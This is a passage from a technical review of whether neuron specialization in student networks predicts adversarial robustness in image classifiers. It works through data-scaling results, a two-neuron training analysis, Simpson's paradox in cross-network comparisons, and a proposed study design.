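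The amount and quality of training data also matter. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often an altered image fooled a network that had classified the original correctly. The fitted success rate was

$$55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} N$$

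percent for $N$ training images, or about 36% at the low end of the range and 23% at the high end. Networks trained on more images also tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.59, so this formula credits data with part of the effect of size. A tenfold increase in network size went with a drop of 13.4 points. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3%. It learned from a carefully selected collection, and networks trained on roughly 155 times as many images did no better.

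This experiment is only loosely comparable with the others. Its alterations included coloured masks, noise, blur and changes of artistic style, which were neither kept small nor tailored to a network's gradients. Class selectivity had opposite effects on robustness to attacks and to ordinary corruptions, so we can't assume that data help equally against both.

### Sparsity changes the model and the test

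Changing the data can also distort experiments meant to isolate specialization. Gorton and Lewis raised superposition in their toy model by making features sparser, and the model became more vulnerable. But each model's test inputs had the same sparsity as its training inputs, so the models differed in their test data as well as in superposition.

They argue that this should make sparse models look more robust because fewer active features open fewer ReLUs, which leaves an attacker fewer gradients to follow. This is plausible, but the number of active features also affects the size of the attack, which is limited to 10% of the average input length. If active features are equally strong, this length grows with the square root of their number, so going from 100 active features to 10 makes the permitted change about 3.2 times smaller. The ordinary reconstruction error also changes. How these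 effects combine depends on how one scores vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis's adversarial training experiments provide a partial check. At a given sparsity, the standard and adversarially trained models receive the same kind of inputs, and the adversarially trained ones had less superposition and were less vulnerable. But adversarial training can improve robustness in other ways, so this comparison replaces one confounder with another. A more direct test would attack models trained at different sparsities on the same set of inputs, with the same attack limit. Another would keep the inputs the same and vary the number of neurons.

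### Specialized early, robust late

Training time can separate specialization from robustness even if the data never change. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this for the classifier with two neurons and two training points mentioned earlier. Its output is

$$\Phi(x) = \max(0,\ w_1 x + b_1) - \max(0,\ w_2 x + b_2).$$

The point 1 belongs to the positive class and the point −1 to the negative class. The loss averages $e^{-y\Phi(x)}$ over the two points, where the class label $y$ is 1 or −1. The best threshold is 0, because an attacker then has to move either point by 1 to reach it.

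Once the loss is below 0.5, the neurons specialize, neuron 1 on the point 1 and neuron 2 on −1. From then on, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds the same amount to the weight and the bias of neuron 1:

$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 + \frac{\eta}{2} e^{-(w_1+b_1)}, \qquad b_1 \leftarrow b_1 + \frac{\eta}{2} e^{-(w_1+b_1)}.$$

The difference $w_1 - b_1$ therefore stays constant, while the neuron's activation at the point 1, $u = w_1 + b_1$, grows by $\eta e^{-u}$ per step. If we treat the steps as continuous growth, the solution after $t$ steps is

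$$u(t) = \ln\big(e^{u(0)} + \eta t\big).$$

For neuron 2, the sum $w_2 + b_2$ stays constant, and its activation at −1, $v = b_2 - w_2$, follows the same formula. Both activations eventually grow like $\ln(\eta t)$, and the difference between them disappears.

The threshold $x^*$ is the point where the two neurons cancel. Writing it in terms of $u$ and $v$ gives

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2} = \frac{C + \frac{1}{2}(v-u)}{D + \frac{1}{2}(u+v)},$$

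with the constants $C = \frac{1}{2}(w_1 - b_1 + w_2 + b_2)$ and $D = \frac{1}{2}(w_1 - b_1 - w_2 - b_2)$. The numerator approaches $C$, and the denominator grows like $\ln(\eta t)$, so after long training

$$x^* \approx \frac{C}{\ln(\eta t)}.$$

When the offset constant $C$ is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.072 from its best position at $\eta t = 1{,}000$ and still 0.036 away at $\eta t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The distance shrinks at this rate in all networks except those with $C = 0$.

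To follow one network through training, we solve these equations for starting weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and starting biases of zero, which give $C = 0.5$ and $D = 1$. Both neurons are specialized from the start, in that each is active on one training point. We also calculate best correlations, using the network that training approaches as the teacher. Its neurons are $\frac{1}{2}(1+x)$ and $\frac{1}{2}(1-x)$ for inputs between −1 and 1, and we compare activations on inputs spread evenly over that range.

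| $\eta t$ | Threshold | Smallest change that flips an answer | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.894 |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.89 | 0.974 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.034 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

The thresholds in the last two rows are slightly below 0.072 and 0.036 because the approximation leaves out $D$. The first two rows are more surprising because specialization rises while robustness falls. The network starts without biases, which gives it the best possible threshold, 0. Neuron 2 has the lower activation on its training point, so it receives larger updates at first. Its bias therefore grows faster, which moves the threshold away from 0. Specialization and robustness both improve later, but the correlation is already 0.996 when the threshold error is still more than half its maximum.

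Smorodinsky and colleagues also trained 10,000 such networks from random starting weights, with biases of zero, and 2,368 learned to classify both points. In about 10% of these successful runs, the offset constant had an absolute value of at least 1. With a constant of 1, bringing the threshold within 0.01 of its best position requires a denominator of about 100, which takes roughly $10^{43}$ steps even at a learning rate of 1.

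How much the slow convergence matters depends on the size of the attack. In the table, an attack of size 0.5 fails at all four times. An attack of size 0.9 fools the network on one of the two points at $\eta t = 10$ and on neither at the other three times. Slow convergence is a serious obstacle only if we need nearly the best possible robustness or the offset constant is large.

The mechanism also depends on the loss. The exponential loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights never settle. The cross-entropy loss that Yang and colleagues used to train students on labels behaves similarly once a network is confident, and slow convergence may have limited the robustness of those students. Their logit-trained students were trained to reproduce fixed numbers, so this mechanism can't explain why 300 epochs on ordinary images improved robustness so much more than 150 epochs on ordinary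 images followed by 150 on rebuilt ones.

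## Does specialization predict robustness across many networks?

Specialization does not determine robustness, because two students had similar curves but unequal robustness. It could still be a useful predictor, just as height predicts weight despite many exceptions. Testing this requires measuring both properties in many networks and defining "predict" clearly.

### Three meanings of "predict"

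The claim that specialization predicts robustness can mean any of the following:

- Ranking within a training method: among networks that differ only in their random starting weights, the more specialized ones are more robust.
- Ranking across training methods: methods that produce more specialized networks also produce more robust ones.
- Intervention: making a network more specialized makes it more robust.

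A measure that ranks networks within a method could help someone choose the most robust of ten finished networks without attacking them. One that ranks networks across methods could help compare defences. Yang and colleagues suggest training networks to specialize as future work, but that would be justified only if increasing specialization makes networks more robust. Their experiments mostly compare single student networks trained with different methods and for different durations, so they mainly test ranking across methods. Leavitt and Morcos did intervene on networks, but they changed class selectivity rather than the specialization that Yang and colleagues measure.

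An invented example shows how much these claims can differ. It has three students per training method, listed in the same order in both columns.

| Training method | Mean best correlation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, labels | 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 | 24%, 22%, 20% |
| Standard, logits | 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 | 62%, 60%, 58% |
| Adversarial | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 | 88%, 86%, 84% |

Across all nine students, the Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.96. Within each training method it is −1, so using the curve to pick the best adversarially trained student would select the worst one. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The table also gives no reason to expect an intervention to work, because the training method could be raising both numbers independently.

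Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, counts the pairs of networks that both columns rank in the same order, subtracts the pairs they rank in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Here the columns agree on the 27 pairs from different methods and disagree on the 9 pairs from the same method, so $\tau = (27 - 9)/36 = 0.5$. The value of $\tau$ therefore depends on how many pairs of each kind the sample contains.

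Differences in architecture can make comparisons between networks misleading, just as differences in training method can. *RobustART* (2021), a robustness benchmark on ImageNet, therefore includes one collection of networks with different architectures and the same training, and another with the same architecture and different training.

### Similarity to biological vision in 144 networks

The closest work to a large study of selectivity and robustness is *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, in which Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested whether networks that process images more like humans and animals are harder to fool. They compared 144 image networks, mostly convolutional, using 105 benchmarks from BrainScore, a public library of tests. The benchmarks fall into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, behavioural benchmarks compare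 its answers with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure its accuracy on ordinary, distorted or unusual images.

They attacked every network with AutoAttack at three $\ell_\infty$ sizes, the largest of which was 1/255. They kept the attacks small because larger ones would have reduced most networks' accuracy to nearly zero, leaving nothing to compare. They excluded seven networks built to imitate the first stage of visual cortex because gradient masking prevented AutoAttack from working on them. Earlier reports that this design improves robustness may therefore have been too optimistic.

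The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy a straight-line fit on each group's average score explains ($R^2$).

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The highest value, 19.4%, corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. At 1/255, none of the three relationships is statistically significant. The results also depend on which networks are in the sample. In an earlier version of the study, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) covered 118 networks and found values of up to 13%, 7.1% and 27% for the same three groups.

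Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did. At the largest attack size, the best neural benchmark measured how closely a network matched recordings of V2, an early area of visual cortex, responding to natural textures. The best engineering benchmarks used pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and networks that classified these pictures by shape were more robust. Hoak and colleagues call these benchmarks strong predictors but show the rank correlations only as colours on a scale from −0.4 to 0.4. Even a correlation of 0.4 would leave 84% of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

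Correlations that large are probably not due to chance. If none of the 105 benchmarks were related to robustness, the largest of their correlations with it across 144 independent networks would typically be a little over 0.2. But many of the networks are variants of the same designs, so the sample is effectively smaller.

Simpson's paradox is a bigger worry. When Hoak and colleagues mapped the networks by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster. Some of the 144 networks were adversarially trained. If those networks make up the cluster, the benchmark scores may mainly reflect the training method, as the curve does in the invented table. The study does not report correlations within each training method.

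Some evidence suggests that similarity to human vision no longer correlates with robustness when all the networks compared are robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the top networks on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard with 1,008 images. The networks matched people's judgments 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, against a ceiling of 86% to 88% set by people's own consistency. More robust networks did not match people's judgments more often. But with 17 networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate one.

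None of these benchmarks can replace the sorted best-correlation curve, even those described as measuring selectivity. A high score on a texture benchmark means that a network resembles the brain, but the brain itself may not be very selective. The V2 benchmark predicts each recording from a weighted combination of many neurons, so a network can score well even when no single neuron matches anything. The shape benchmarks score only the network's answers. The 144 networks also have no teacher network with neurons that theirs could match.

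### Kim and colleagues' test of 17 measures

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, did not study specialization, but their design is a good model for a study that would. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, covering the combinations of eight settings:

- three architectures
- standard training and three kinds of adversarial training
- one or ten attack steps during training
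- two optimizers
- four batch sizes
- with or without data augmentation
- with or without extra data
- with or without early stopping

For each network they computed 17 measures that other researchers had linked to robustness or generalization, such as the size of the weights, the confidence of the answers and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. They calculated Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images.

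They calculated it in two ways. One changes a single setting, such as the training method, while keeping the other seven fixed, then averages $\tau$ over all such small groups. The other keeps one setting fixed and lets the rest vary:

$$\pi_k = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_k}\big[\tau(\text{all networks with setting } k \text{ equal to } \theta_k)\big].$$

The second calculation can expose Simpson's paradox. For example, the measure based on the overall size of the weights has a $\tau$ of 0.18 across all networks but 0.37 within a single architecture. Its values range from about 50 to 100 in the smallest architecture and from about 140 to 200 in a larger one, so comparisons between architectures mostly reflect the architecture. Another measure, boundary thickness, has a $\tau$ of −0.02 overall but predicts the gap well among networks with ordinary PGD adversarial training, the only kind on which its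 inventors had tested it.

No measure worked in every setting. The strongest predictor was the average loss on attacked training images, with a $\tau$ of −0.78. Part of this correlation is expected, because a network that has memorized its attacked training images has a low loss on them and usually a large gap. Among networks with a similar loss on these images, the size of the input gradient was the best remaining predictor, with a $\tau$ of −0.35. It also worked on more than 100 RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Measures of flatness, which describe how little the loss changes when the weights change, were mostly poor predictors.

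However, a small gap does not imply robustness, because a network that fails on every attacked image, in training and testing alike, has a gap of zero. When Kim and colleagues used robust accuracy on test images as the target instead, the $\tau$ for the input gradient weakened from −0.42 to −0.17. Their best linear fit explained 91% of the variation in the gap but only 48% of the variation in robust accuracy. Tests of specialization should therefore use robust accuracy as the target, though it seems harder to predict.

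Research on ordinary generalization had already found similar problems. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compared 24 measures in 1.6 million ranking tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Averaging the results hid many failures, and no measure predicted generalization in every setting. *Position* (2025) recommends checking whether a measure stays stable when modest changes, such as to the optimizer or network size, barely affect performance. The sorted curve might fail this check because adding neurons raises the best correlations by chance.

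### No later test of the curve

Apparently nobody has tested the sorted best-correlation curve against robust accuracy since 2021, whether on larger convolutional networks, transformers or language models. One obstacle is that the curve requires a teacher. Researchers can attack hundreds of downloaded networks, but to compute curves they have to train a teacher and then every student. The studies that matched neurons between copies of GPT-2 needed no teacher, but they did not measure robustness.

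*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) is the closest later work, but it compares whole layers. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich tested the idea that robust networks for the same task all end up alike. They compared the last hidden layers of pairs of networks trained against attacks of the same size. On the full ImageNet data set, the layers became more similar as the size of the training attack increased, by all four similarity measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four showed a significant relationship.

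The choice of inputs mattered too. When Klabunde and colleagues used images rebuilt to contain only the features that one network relies on, similarity rose with robustness on all three data sets. On ordinary photographs, as the networks became more robust, their answers agreed less.

All four similarity measures stay the same when a layer is rotated, so these results are not evidence about single neurons. But they show that a relationship between robustness and hidden layers can hold on one data set and largely disappear on another, and Yang and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only one data set.

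### The missing test

A decisive test would combine Yang and colleagues' teachers with a design like that of Kim and colleagues. We could train 20 students by each of six methods, such as standard training on labels, on logits or with noise, and several kinds of adversarial training. Within one method, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Subtracting each method's average and pooling all 120 students would lower that threshold to about 0.18. Repeating this on three data sets would take 360 students, about a quarter as many networks as Kim and colleagues trained, and the students could be much smaller than those networks.

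To remove the effect of ordinary accuracy, we should compare students that agree with the teacher equally often on unmodified images. We could save each student at many points during training and compare only the saved versions that agree with the teacher on, for example, 94% to 95% of these images.

The attacks should include AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes and in more than one norm. AutoAttack normally treats the original label as correct, so we would also need a version that recomputes the teacher's answer on each changed image. Reporting both results would show whether the curve predicts ordinary robustness or only agreement with the teacher.

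To be useful, the curve would also have to improve predictions that already use simpler measures, such as the size of the input gradient, agreement with the teacher on slightly noisy images, and robust accuracy under a short PGD attack. It would have to do this even for training methods and data sets not used to fit the predictions. The PGD measure would be hard to improve on, since Kim and colleagues found that the generalization gaps under PGD and AutoAttack lay almost on a straight line for 30 RobustBench networks, with two exceptions.

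Even if the curve passed, we wouldn't know whether specialization causes robustness. To test this, we could train one group of students with a reward for having single neurons that match the teacher's. A control group would get the same reward for matching each teacher neuron with a weighted combination of neurons. Both groups would learn about the teacher's hidden layers, but only the first would have to specialize. If the first group were more robust at the same accuracy on unmodified images, that would be good evidence that specialization itself helps. If both groups improved equally, the extra information about the teacher would be the more likely cause.
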